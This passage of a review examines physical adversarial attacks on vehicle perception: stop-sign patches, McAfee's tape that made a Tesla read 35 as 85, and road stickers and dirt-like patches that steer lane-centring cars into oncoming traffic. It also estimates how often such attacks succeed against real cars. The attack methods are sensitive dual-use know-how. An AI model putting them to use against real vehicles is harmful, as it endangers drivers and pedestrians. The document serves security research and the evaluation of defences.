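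The printed patch worked best at close range, nearly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues filmed, where success was highest far away. Wu and colleagues explain that the camera could not capture the patch in enough detail from a distance. A car at 25 mph would have had about 14 clear frames of the sign before the attack took effect, easily enough for a tracker to start following it. The patch fooled the detector thoroughly, but probably too late to stop the car from braking in time.

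Their simulated car did worse. It began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames, two of them consecutive, within a short window. With a clean sign, it always stopped before the line at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h (about 25 mph), it missed over half of them, even after the team weakened the attack by adjusting the patch's brightness most of the way to match its surroundings. When the brightness matched fully, the car still missed more than 10%.

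This supports the claim that SysAdv can defeat a complete system, using a different simulator and software from a different team. The outdoor result suggests caution in applying any simulation result to real conditions, since a simulated camera may preserve detail that a real one loses at 20 metres. In a separate vehicle security challenge, which also involved no braking, a camera was mounted on a car moving at 20 km/h, and two versions of the patch hid the sign in 72% and 76% of frames.

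An attack can also delay a stop without preventing it. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), five altered stop signs lowered a detector's performance in simulation and made automatic braking start late.

### Three attacks on four production cars

The detectors in these simulations were public research models. To test cars on sale, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past altered signs on the roof of a car park.

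The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models outdoors, again those by Eykholt's, Zhao's and Jia's teams. They computed a pattern for each attack against each of two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations to test. The researchers ran each combination three times on sunny afternoons, checking the light with a meter. Each run started about 50 metres away, beyond the range at which the car recognised a clean sign.

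The team judged success by what the car displayed to the driver. An attack to hide a stop sign succeeded if the sign never appeared before the car passed it. The cars display a new speed limit only as they pass the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if no limit appeared then.

All the cars displayed the clean signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. They were Eykholt's attack computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's computed on YOLO v5. Jia's attack, which had fooled a production car in its own paper, failed on all four cars.

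The overall success rate is therefore 6.67%, which Wang, Xie and colleagues compare with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 51.6% is an average share of video frames, while the 6.67% is the share of combinations that defeated a whole system. Individual results also varied widely. Eykholt's team had reported a success rate of only 18.9% for transfer to another detector, yet one of its patterns worked every time on a car the team had never studied.

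Three runs can't rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that succeeds in half of all runs would still fail three times in a row with a probability of one in eight.

### Sign memory

While looking for the cause of so many failures, the team found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. They parked each car, held up a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, either displaying a speed limit as they passed the empty spot or continuing to display a stop sign until they had passed it. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, did not retain the sign in any trial.

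An ordinary tracker deletes its record after at most about three seconds without a detection. Sign memory, which the paper calls spatial memorization, lasts until the car has passed the sign's position. With this memory, recognizing the sign for one second during the approach is enough to defeat a hiding attack, but an appearing attack also needs only one second of false recognition to succeed.

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Suppose a car must detect a sign for a time t before storing it in memory. At speed v, the car travels vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains m = d/(vt) segments, each long enough for the car to store the sign. At 25 mph, with t at half a second, the last 30 metres contain about five segments.

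Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the attack's chances of success in each segment. Hiding has to succeed in all of them. If the segments are independent, the chances multiply:

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An appearing attack has to succeed in only one. It fails only if it fails in every segment, so

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Researchers usually measure success in n equal distance bands, which rarely match the segments. Each band holds m/n segments, so the team raises each band's success rate to that power:

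SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

SysHA estimates the system-level success of a hiding attack, and SysAA that of an appearing attack. Suppose a car's approach has five segments and an attack succeeds half the time in each. A hiding attack must succeed in every segment, so its probability of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, so its probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Counting frames would give 50% for both.

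The team applied SysHA to its own outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks. It averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times from a twentieth of a second to a full second:

| Attack | Frames missed, known detector | SysHA, known detector | Frames missed, six other detectors | SysHA, six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
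| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Eykholt's stickers hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Because the score is a product, the 5-to-10-metre band lowers it more than any other.

Unlike with hiding attacks, accounting for sign memory raises the measured success rate of appearing attacks. When success was counted by frames, Zhao's hiding attack on a known detector was about three times as successful as the same team's appearing attack. With sign memory included, the success rate was 87.6% for the appearing attack and 45.1% for the hiding attack. On unfamiliar detectors, the rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

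Appearing attacks are this easy only if the car acts on a brief detection. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car ignored false stop signs on pedestrians' clothing unless two pedestrians walked along with the car and kept the pattern in view.

### What happens when segments are not independent

The multiplication in these formulas assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next, which is unlikely. The printed pattern, car and lighting are the same in each segment, so an attack that works at 20 metres will usually also work at 15.

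In the extreme case, an attack succeeds either in every segment or in none. If each segment still has a 50% success rate, hiding and appearing attacks both succeed half the time, and sign memory makes no difference. In a less extreme case, the attack's success rate varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. The average is still 50%, but over many days a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five segments, works one time in six (17%). An appearing attack works five times in six.

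Positive correlation of this kind makes hiding easier than SysHA implies and appearing harder than SysAA implies. However strong the correlation is, hiding succeeds overall at most as often as in its least successful segment, and appearing at least as often as in its most successful one.

The formulas also assume that the chance of an attack working for a whole segment equals the share of frames in which it works, but a half-second segment contains about ten frames. Hiding a sign is harder than SysHA implies if the car needs to detect it in only one frame to remember it, and easier if the car needs ten detections in a row. Carmakers do not publish which rule they use.

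In the production cars, every combination worked in all three runs or in none, so the results look strongly correlated. If each run had an independent 12.6% chance of success, the average SysHA for unfamiliar detectors, about one combination in 500 would succeed three times in a row, but the team found two in 30. Success seems to depend mainly on how a particular pattern interacts with a particular car's model, and much less on luck during the approach.

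### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang, Xie and colleagues describe sign memory as one potential major factor in the low success rate. Their own results allow a rough check:

| Car | Sign memory | Stop-sign attacks that worked | Speed-limit attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | 0 of 6 | not recognised |
| C2 | yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | yes | not recognised | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | yes | not recognised | 0 of 6 |

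Memory does not seem to be the main protection, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and the only car that failed had it. Memory also cannot explain why that car missed altered stop signs but never an altered speed limit sign, since the car retained both kinds of sign equally well.

The scoring rule may account for some of this. A stop-sign attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it. If a brief display was enough, an attack had to work along the whole approach even against a car without memory, so the test would have shown little difference between cars with and without it.

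The simpler explanation for most of the 28 failures is that the patterns did not fool the carmakers' models for long enough, or at all. They had hidden the sign from the six research detectors in only about 39% of frames. Memory would then defeat an already weak attack, but it can't help a car whose detector never recognises the sign, as seems to have happened with C2. The team can't say why C2's detector was so vulnerable, but suggests that the maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer designs.

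A proper test would run the same detector once with its memory on and once with it off. Only the manufacturers can do that with a commercial system.

### How far the car-park results apply to the road

The team drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, instead of 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has five times as many chances to recognise the sign. Suppose the car takes half a second to form a memory of the sign, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time in each segment of the last 30 metres. By the SysHA formula, that attack would hide the sign on 57% of approaches at 25 mph but only 6% at 5 mph. Hiding the sign was therefore much harder in the test than it would be in normal traffic, and some of the 28 failed attacks might have succeeded at road speed.

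The same reasoning makes the two successes more striking. If the segments are independent, an attack would need a success rate of more than 99% in each segment to have a 50% chance of succeeding three times in a row at 5 mph. Those two patterns must have hidden the stop sign from C2 almost continuously, in bright sunshine.

Judging success by the dashboard display can also count an attack as a failure when the car recognises the sign too late to stop. A car that recognises a stop sign 7 metres away will display it, but at 25 mph a car that brakes for signs would already be too close to stop. SysHA has the same weakness. In the simulation study, SysAdv did not hide the sign from YOLO v5 in any frame between 5 and 10 metres, so its SysHA is zero, yet the simulated car crossed the line in all ten runs at 35 mph.

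The study also did not test whether any of the four cars would have slowed for a stop sign, clean or altered, so the successful attacks on C2 may have removed only a displayed reminder to the driver.

Readers also cannot tell which car failed. Wang, Xie and colleagues name five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, and say they tested four of them. They estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car the five brands sold, including the brand they did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

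No team seems to have published results from repeating the hiding tests on later production cars. In the closest later work, Ma and colleagues tested an appearing attack on production cars, and it nearly always worked. They drove each car away between runs to clear its memory, so one success could not carry over into the next run. The high success rate fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but it is weak evidence for the role of memory. Their speed-limit poster had already fooled a research detector in nearly every frame, so a car without memory would probably have displayed the sign too.

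Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their findings to all the manufacturers they tested. Because they did not identify C2, nobody outside those companies can check whether an update has fixed its stop-sign recognition.

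## Tape on speed-limit signs

Some cars let the driver set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera reads, so a misread sign can change the car's speed as well as the dashboard display. In February 2020 the security company McAfee showed that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign could make a Tesla speed up towards 85 mph. McAfee's researchers wanted the camera to detect the sign but misread the number, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide speed-limit signs from production cars and failed.

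### From a webcam to two Teslas

McAfee's researchers describe their work in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), where ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. They first repeated the published attacks on stop signs. They built a classifier, connected it to a webcam, and designed stickers that made it label a stop sign "Added Lane". They then switched to speed-limit signs because, they said, cars did not yet rely on stop signs to apply the brakes.

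The classifier read a clean 35 mph sign correctly with 95.93% confidence. It still read the sign correctly when the researchers covered part of it or put stickers in random places. Stickers in positions designed for the attack made the classifier read the sign as 45 mph. The attack also worked on three standard image networks.

The next target was the camera in a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Mobileye, an Israeli company that Intel then owned, supplied the camera and its EyeQ3 chip. With four stickers on the sign, the camera read 35 as 85 almost at once. The researchers removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop, but it persisted even with a single piece of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

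McAfee presents this as a black-box transfer attack, but the tape, unlike the earlier stickers, was not computed by an algorithm. A 3 with a longer middle bar looks slightly more like an 8, which is presumably why the camera read it as one. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether computed patterns transfer to commercial cameras. It also suggests that dirt or wear in the wrong place could sometimes have the same effect.

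A year earlier, Harman, a car-electronics company, had produced better evidence on computed patterns. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis and colleagues showed about 1,500 altered speed signs on a television screen to a second classifier, kept the roughly 100 that fooled it from over 90% of viewpoints, and chose some of those by hand to print. They then drove a production car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, and did so on almost every lap. Some made the reader freeze for about a minute, which the team counted as a success.

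The 40% is a share of signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so a computed pattern picked at random would do much worse. The team recorded only the sign reader's output, while McAfee also recorded the car's speed.

### What the driver had to switch on

Tesla's Speed Assist, introduced in 2014, determined the speed limit and displayed it. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a speed that the driver had chosen and kept a distance from the car in front. McAfee's researchers learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that drivers could tap the cruise-control lever twice to set the cruising speed to the limit displayed by Speed Assist.

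The camera misread the sign, and an 85 appeared on the instrument display. The driver then double-tapped the lever, the cruise control took 85 as its target, and the car accelerated. McAfee told The Register (*Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit*) that the driver had to engage the cruise control after the misreading, so a car already cruising at 35 would presumably have stayed at 35 if the driver left the lever alone. McAfee also thought the effect was possible only with the first version of this cruise control.

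The car never reached 85 mph because the driver braked at about 50 mph. Some press accounts were unclear about this. Business Insider, for example, wrote that the car started to accelerate "by 50mph", which is the difference between the two speed limits.

The tape did not always work either. Over four days the researchers tested a Model X 125 times with various arrangements of tape, including 43 tests with the single strip on the 3. The camera read the sign as 85 in 25 of those 43 tests, or 58%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 72%. McAfee also reported that the cruise control took the wrong target speed in 100% of the cases where the camera had misread the sign.

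The danger depends on how soon the driver reacts. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it goes from 35 to 50 mph in a little over three seconds and reaches 85 mph after about eleven. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph, 42 from 50 mph and 120 from 85 mph. The demonstration can't show how quickly an ordinary driver would react, because the person at the wheel expected the car to speed up.

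Stumpf (2020) pointed out in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the Tesla's cruise control still responded mainly to the vehicle in front, so the tape could not send the car into stopped traffic. Distance-keeping cruise control gives less protection at bends, at junctions and around pedestrians.

### How McAfee, Mobileye and others judged it

Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that McAfee did not claim to have found a serious danger to motorists. Steve Povolny, who led the research group, thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would see the attack in the wild before cars were truly autonomous. In its own post, McAfee called the work "highly academic". Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, argued in *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign* (brad, 2020) that nobody was likely to try the attack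 and that it was unlikely to cause any danger if they did.

But Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene that such attacks are dangerous because the attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings, not the car itself. She wanted autonomous cars to pass a vision test.

Mobileye replied that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving, which is a fair point. It also said that the same tape could fool a human driver, which is doubtful. Jalopnik rejected that claim outright in *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding*, arguing that no sober, sighted person would misread the sign, but neither Mobileye nor Jalopnik tested it. McAfee mentioned that many people who saw the taped sign didn't notice any alteration, which suggests they read it as 35. A person who did read it as 85 would probably also wonder why that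 road had such a high limit.

Nobody reproduced the effect on newer equipment, but there is little evidence. Mobileye told McAfee that its more recent cameras handled such cases. The one 2020 vehicle the researchers tested with the latest Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, but they described this testing as very limited.

Newer Teslas were safe from the tape only because they could not read speed-limit signs. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and for some years its replacement lacked this ability, as Tesla noted in an early Model 3 manual. By October 2020 the Model 3 could read the signs, and a British YouTube channel got one to accept fake limits, according to Loveday (2020), in *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs*. The car read the imitation signs correctly but wrongly accepted them as real.

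Neither Tesla nor Mobileye told McAfee of any plan to fix the older cars. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable system, which Tesla fitted from September 2014 to October 2016. Other carmakers also used the EyeQ3, for which Stumpf's rough upper estimate was 5.7 million vehicles. Some reports cited 40 million vehicles, which was McAfee's number for Mobileye cameras of all kinds. Stumpf found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on the other makes.

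### Checks that can catch a false limit

Cars can still set their speed from the signs they read. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, a page of its current Model 3 manual, says drivers using cruise control can touch the speed-limit icon to adopt the detected limit, so the driver still has to confirm the number, as in 2016. Other designs need no confirmation. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance*, a test protocol from the European crash-rating body, defines "intelligent" adaptive cruise control as a system in which the recognised limit sets the speed "with or without driver confirmation". A car that doesn't require confirmation would lack the step that most restricted McAfee's attack.

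New cars in the European Union must also have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which displays the limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or gently slows the car. If ISA is the only function that uses the sign, a falsely high limit removes a warning but does not make the car accelerate. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University projected a false 90 km/h sign from a drone. The Mobileye device that read it only informed the driver, so the false limit did not make the car accelerate either. A falsely low limit could slow a car that acts on it.

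A car with a stored speed limit for the road can compare it with the camera's reading. Nissan's 2025 manual for the Juke Hybrid describes a displayed limit that combines map data with live sign recognition. Mobileye builds its own map from the cameras of passing vehicles and recommends it as a backup when a sign is worn or hidden.

It is hard to decide which speed limit a car should follow when its camera and map disagree. At roadworks, the sign is right and the map is wrong. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports that temporary limits are often missing from maps and that automated vehicles have failed to notice or act on them. A car that always followed the map would drive too fast past the workers, but the map can't protect against altered signs if the car always follows its camera.

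Temporary limits are nearly always lower than permanent ones, so a car could partly protect itself by accepting readings below the map's limit and distrusting those far above it. This rule would have caught the 85 reading, but it would not catch a forged low limit. It would also fail where the map is out of date or the system places the car on the wrong road. Tesla warns of both map problems, and gives the example of a car on an ordinary street being placed on a nearby motorway.

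Some systems use no map data. Mobileye (2023) announced the first camera-only ISA to win approval across the EU and said it performed better than map-based systems. According to Mobileye (2024), the Mobileye 8 device also works without map data. Dropping the map may well reduce ordinary errors, since maps cause some of them, but it also removes an independent check on the sign.

A plausibility check lets software reject a number that makes no sense for the country or the road. The simplest version is a list of legal limits, but it would not have stopped the 85 mph misreading, because 85 is a real limit on a toll road in Texas. Checking the number against the type of road would work better. Mobileye's software already classifies roads by their appearance as motorways, expressways, inter-urban, urban or residential. The company describes this as a way to work out the limit when signs are missing,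 which is different from overruling a sign that is there.

Even a strict plausibility check would pass a small change. McAfee's laboratory stickers turned 35 into 45, and many roads could have either limit.

Software might also recognise that someone has damaged a sign. The Mobileye 8 overview says that signs with significant damage, including vandalism, "might be ignored". The wording comes from the EU's approval rules, which require undamaged and uncovered signs during the assessment, so a system can pass without being tested on a taped one. Mobileye 8 keeps the last limit it detected, even a false one, until it detects a new one, so a car that ignores a damaged 30 sign continues with the limit from the previous road.

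Heavy vehicles in Europe have a device that limits their top speed. Mobileye 8 accounts for it in one case, using 90 km/h for a French coach whose default limit would be 100 but whose device stops it at 90. Such a cap limits the error a misread sign can cause, but 90 km/h is still far too fast for a town. Tesla drivers can set their own limit, which signs cannot change, but it controls only the warnings.

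McAfee's driver saw the wrong number and felt the car accelerate, which is about as much warning as a driver can get. In *Intelligent Speed Assist*, the corresponding manual page for European markets, Tesla tells drivers not to rely on the system to determine the speed limit. Still, according to research reviewed in the work-zone paper, people using adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance are more likely to exceed posted limits, particularly when the car holds an earlier speed. Drivers who have stopped watching their speed are less likely to notice a false limit.

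Vehicles that drive themselves need more from the map because no driver is watching. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) explains that Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a person to take over, use detailed maps that include traffic signs. In a reply to a reader, Templeton argued that a changed sign would be glaringly obvious to a robotaxi with such a map. Human drivers check the map first, every later robotaxi confirms it, and the vehicle can call for remote help if it can't tell what has changed. This is a commentator's reasoning and has not been tested the way McAfee tested the Tesla. It also depends on the operator logging real changes quickly, which is again a problem at roadworks.

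### How often cars get the limit wrong anyway

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars over about 4,500 miles of ordinary roads for more than three weeks in 2026. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three. The first column follows the EU's method and shows the share of the distance over which the displayed limit is correct. The second shows how many speed-limit changes the car got right.

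| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

To win approval, a system must show the correct limit over 90% of a 250-mile route and display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. All three cars met the 90% requirement. The MG got 25.7% of limit changes wrong, counting those it missed, but it showed the wrong limit over only 8.7% of the distance because most wrong limits don't last long. Its typical error covered about a third of the average stretch between changes. For the other two cars, it was less than a fifth.

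These are errors of the whole system, including its map. The Tesla did worst in the countryside, where its map data was weaker, and also had trouble with LED signs. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists other everyday causes of error, including dirty or bent signs, signs for an exit road, and signs on the back of another vehicle. Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham told Autocar that these cars' systems represent 10% of those in new cars (*Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*).

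Some of the errors were as implausible as those in McAfee's test. All three cars displayed speed limits that do not exist in Britain, and the testers repeatedly saw 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. In Awan (2026), *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Thatcham warned that such a reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the cruise control follows the displayed limit. Its engineer Yousif Al-Ani called for software that filters out limits a country does not use. Some cars on sale still lacked this basic check six years after the Tesla demonstration.

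Deliberate tampering would have to be very common to add much to these totals. If one speed-limit sign in 10,000 had tape on it, and every car misread taped signs as often as the 2016 Model X, the tape would cause about one false reading per 17,000 limit changes. The BMW, the best of Thatcham's three cars, gets nearly one in ten limit changes wrong even without tampering, so there would be about 1,700 ordinary errors for each one caused by tape. About one sign in six would need tape for tampering to match the BMW's ordinary error rate.

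Drivers also speed when no sign is misread. *Intelligent speed assistance protocol*, from IIHS, a safety research institute funded by US insurers, cites a 2024 survey in which 50% of US drivers said they had exceeded a freeway limit by 15 mph in the past month, and 37% said they had exceeded the limit on a residential street by 10 mph.

Error counts leave out the size of each error. When the Tesla in Thatcham's test was wrong, it was usually out by 10 mph, whereas the tape added 50 mph. An attacker can also choose which sign to alter, such as one before a sharp bend or a school, and every vulnerable car that passed would then encounter the tape. Even there, a car like McAfee's would speed up only if its driver asked for the new limit, had no car in front, and let it keep accelerating.

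## False lane markings that change steering

Lane centring, a common form of driver assistance, steers towards the middle of the lane that the camera detects. A false line can therefore turn the wheels without any action by the driver, whereas McAfee's tape changed a Tesla's speed only after the driver had used the cruise-control lever.

### From lane lines to a steering angle

As Sato, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), lane centring usually starts with a neural network that finds points along the left and right lane lines in the front camera's image. Software fits a smooth curve through each set of points and takes the line midway between the two curves as the path to follow. If left(d) and right(d) are the sideways positions of the lane lines at a distance d ahead, then

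path(d) = ½ × (left(d) + right(d))

If a false marking shifts the detected left line by a metre and the right line stays where it is, the path shifts by half a metre. A controller then calculates the steering angle needed to follow the shifted path, and the steering motor turns the wheels towards that angle.

Sato and colleagues studied OpenPilot, the driver-assistance package that controlled speed in Wang and colleagues' stop-sign simulation. On the cars in the study, OpenPilot changes the steering angle gradually, by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. A new camera image arrives every twentieth of a second, so one misread image can change the angle by at most 1.25 degrees. At 45 mph, that moves the car about 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next image arrives.

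A false marking therefore has to fool the network in many images in a row, much as a sticker on a stop sign has to keep working for longer than the tracker retains the sign. The car's movement makes this harder. Once the car begins to turn left, the camera records more of the road on the left, and a pattern designed for a car driving straight may stop working.

### Why a network may accept a false line

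Real lane lines are often worn, broken or covered. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) attributes most lane-keeping failures to faded markings, low contrast between lines and road, and sharp curves. The related dataset *OpenLKA* (2025) covers 389 hours of driving in 62 production models. A carmaker can reduce such failures by training the lane-detection network on many pictures of incomplete lines, so that it can detect a line from a few fragments.

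If a network can detect a lane line from a few fragments, it may also report one from fragments that were never part of a line. Requiring less evidence for a detection means the network misses fewer real lines but reports more false ones.

### Three stickers at a crossroads

This trade-off appears in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S 75 with 2018 software.

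The researchers first tried to hide a lane line from a Tesla. In stored images, heavy noise over the left line removed it from the network's output, while fainter noise made almost no difference. Physical patches around a line on the ground also removed it from the car's display, but the researchers expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that hiding a line inconspicuously from a moving Tesla would be difficult. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

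The lab then tried an appearing attack, which makes the network detect a lane line where there is none. When they added three tiny squares to a stored image, the network reported a lane line with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at a crossroads, where the real lines stop. The car was in Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring mode, and followed the stickers as if they continued its right-hand line. Halfway across, it treated the line between the two directions of traffic as its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab's report doesn't give the car's speed or the number of runs.

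The same report describes a separate attack in which the lab steered a Tesla with a gamepad after breaking into its Autopilot computer over a wireless connection. Tesla had fixed the flaw by the time the lab published. The stickers work on a car that nobody has hacked, but the researchers designed them using access to their own car's computer, which let them feed altered images to the lane network and read its output.

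Tesla called the lane attack unrealistic because a driver can override Autopilot at any time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. Business Insider reported that the company also said no customer had ever had these problems in real driving. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought the demonstration raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

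### 5.1 metres into the oncoming lane

Members of the lab then worked with university researchers to automate the search for markings. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) scored each candidate by dividing the visibility of the false line in the network's output by the marking's visibility in the camera image, so a faint marking that produced a strong false line scored highly. Because the team could not see the network's internal calculations, its algorithm tried many markings and moved towards those that scored best.

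The best markings were thin, faint strips, about 2 centimetres wide on average. They scored 563 and 579 in two scenes with clean ground and nothing else in view, but only 108 on dirty ground. In all five scenes, the network had detected no line on the side where the team then added the marking, so the scores don't show whether a strip could override a real line.

For the driving test, the team put white stickers on the ground at a crossroads and let the car cross in Autosteer at an average of just over 40 km/h. With nobody touching the controls, the car swerved 5.1 metres to the left, more than two and a half times its own width, and carried on in the oncoming lane. This is the best evidence that a false marking can steer a full-size production car, but the team gives no success rate over repeated drives. The car was also the same model with the same software version as in 2019, so the test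 extends the earlier work rather than independently confirming it.

Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's behaviour, and repeated that drivers must pay full attention while using Autosteer. It did not mention any plan to fix the weakness.

### A patch that looks like dirt

Both Tesla tests used junctions, where lane centring has few real lines to follow. Sato and colleagues wanted an attack that would work between clear lane lines and succeed before a driver could react. Their attack is a large printed road patch with a pattern that resembles dirt. The patch leaves the real lane lines visible, and its pattern is always darker than the lines.

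The researchers designed the pattern with full knowledge of OpenPilot's lane network. An algorithm can't easily work backwards from the steering angle to the pattern, because parts of the steering calculation have no usable gradient. They therefore had the algorithm adjust the pattern to bend the car's planned path, which depends smoothly on the detected lines. At each step, a simple model of the car's motion predicted how far the car would already have turned, and the algorithm altered the next camera image to match.

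The team tested the patches on 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half from highways and half from local roads. In each clip it attacked once to the left and once to the right, giving 80 scenarios. The patches were 24 to 36 metres long. Depending on how faint the pattern was, 97.5% to 100% of attacks pushed the car to the lane line within 2.5 seconds, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

In a further test, Sato and colleagues compared their patch with two simpler attacks over the same area of road:

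| Length of altered road | Dirt patch | Pattern designed for one camera image | Painted false lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The middle column shows how much predicting the car's own movement improves the attack. The last column suggests that a short false line like Tencent's would rarely work where real lines are present, at least on OpenPilot.

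These success rates come from patches that Sato and colleagues inserted digitally into recorded video. They did not drive over a full-size patch on a road, because they had no private test track and OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph on their car. They ran three separate tests to cover the steps missing from the video experiments.

The researchers first printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. They had used an algorithm to design the patch to produce a steering angle of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the printed version produced 24.5. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect held at 12 lighting levels, from dusk to an overcast midday. This is good evidence that a printed pattern can fool the network, although the camera was stationary on a tripod.

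The second test used a 70-metre patch in a driving simulator. The simulated car started from 18 different positions and hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

In the third test, the researchers drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at 28 mph on a dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They used software to replace the lane network's output with the false lines recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false lines and in none of the ten runs without them. Toyota's collision warning sounded in five of the ten crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. The test shows what happens once the network is wrong, but not how often a patch on a real road would make it wrong.

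It is also unclear how far the attack extends beyond OpenPilot, because no other maker's lane centring was open to this kind of test. When the team tried patches on versions of OpenPilot's network other than those they were designed for, the average success rate was 63%.

### How far a car drifts before a driver reacts

Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful when the side of the car reaches the lane line. A Toyota RAV4 that starts in the middle of its lane reaches the line after drifting 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

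Take a car on the local road at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, and suppose that its sideways acceleration is constant. To drift 0.285 metres in 0.9 seconds, it needs 2 × 0.285 / 0.9², or about 0.7 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. The drift grows with the square of the time:

| Time since the drift began | Distance travelled | Sideways drift | Distance past the line |
|---|---|---|---|
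| 0.9 s | 18 m | 0.3 m | 0 m |
| 1.3 s | 26 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 2.2 m | 1.9 m |

An oncoming car of the same width, in the middle of its own lane, would also be 0.285 metres from the line. The two cars would touch after a drift of 0.57 metres, which takes about 1.3 seconds, well before a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds would start to steer back. The last row may overstate the drift, though, because at 45 mph the car crosses a 36-metre patch in 1.8 seconds, and the camera then films only ordinary road.

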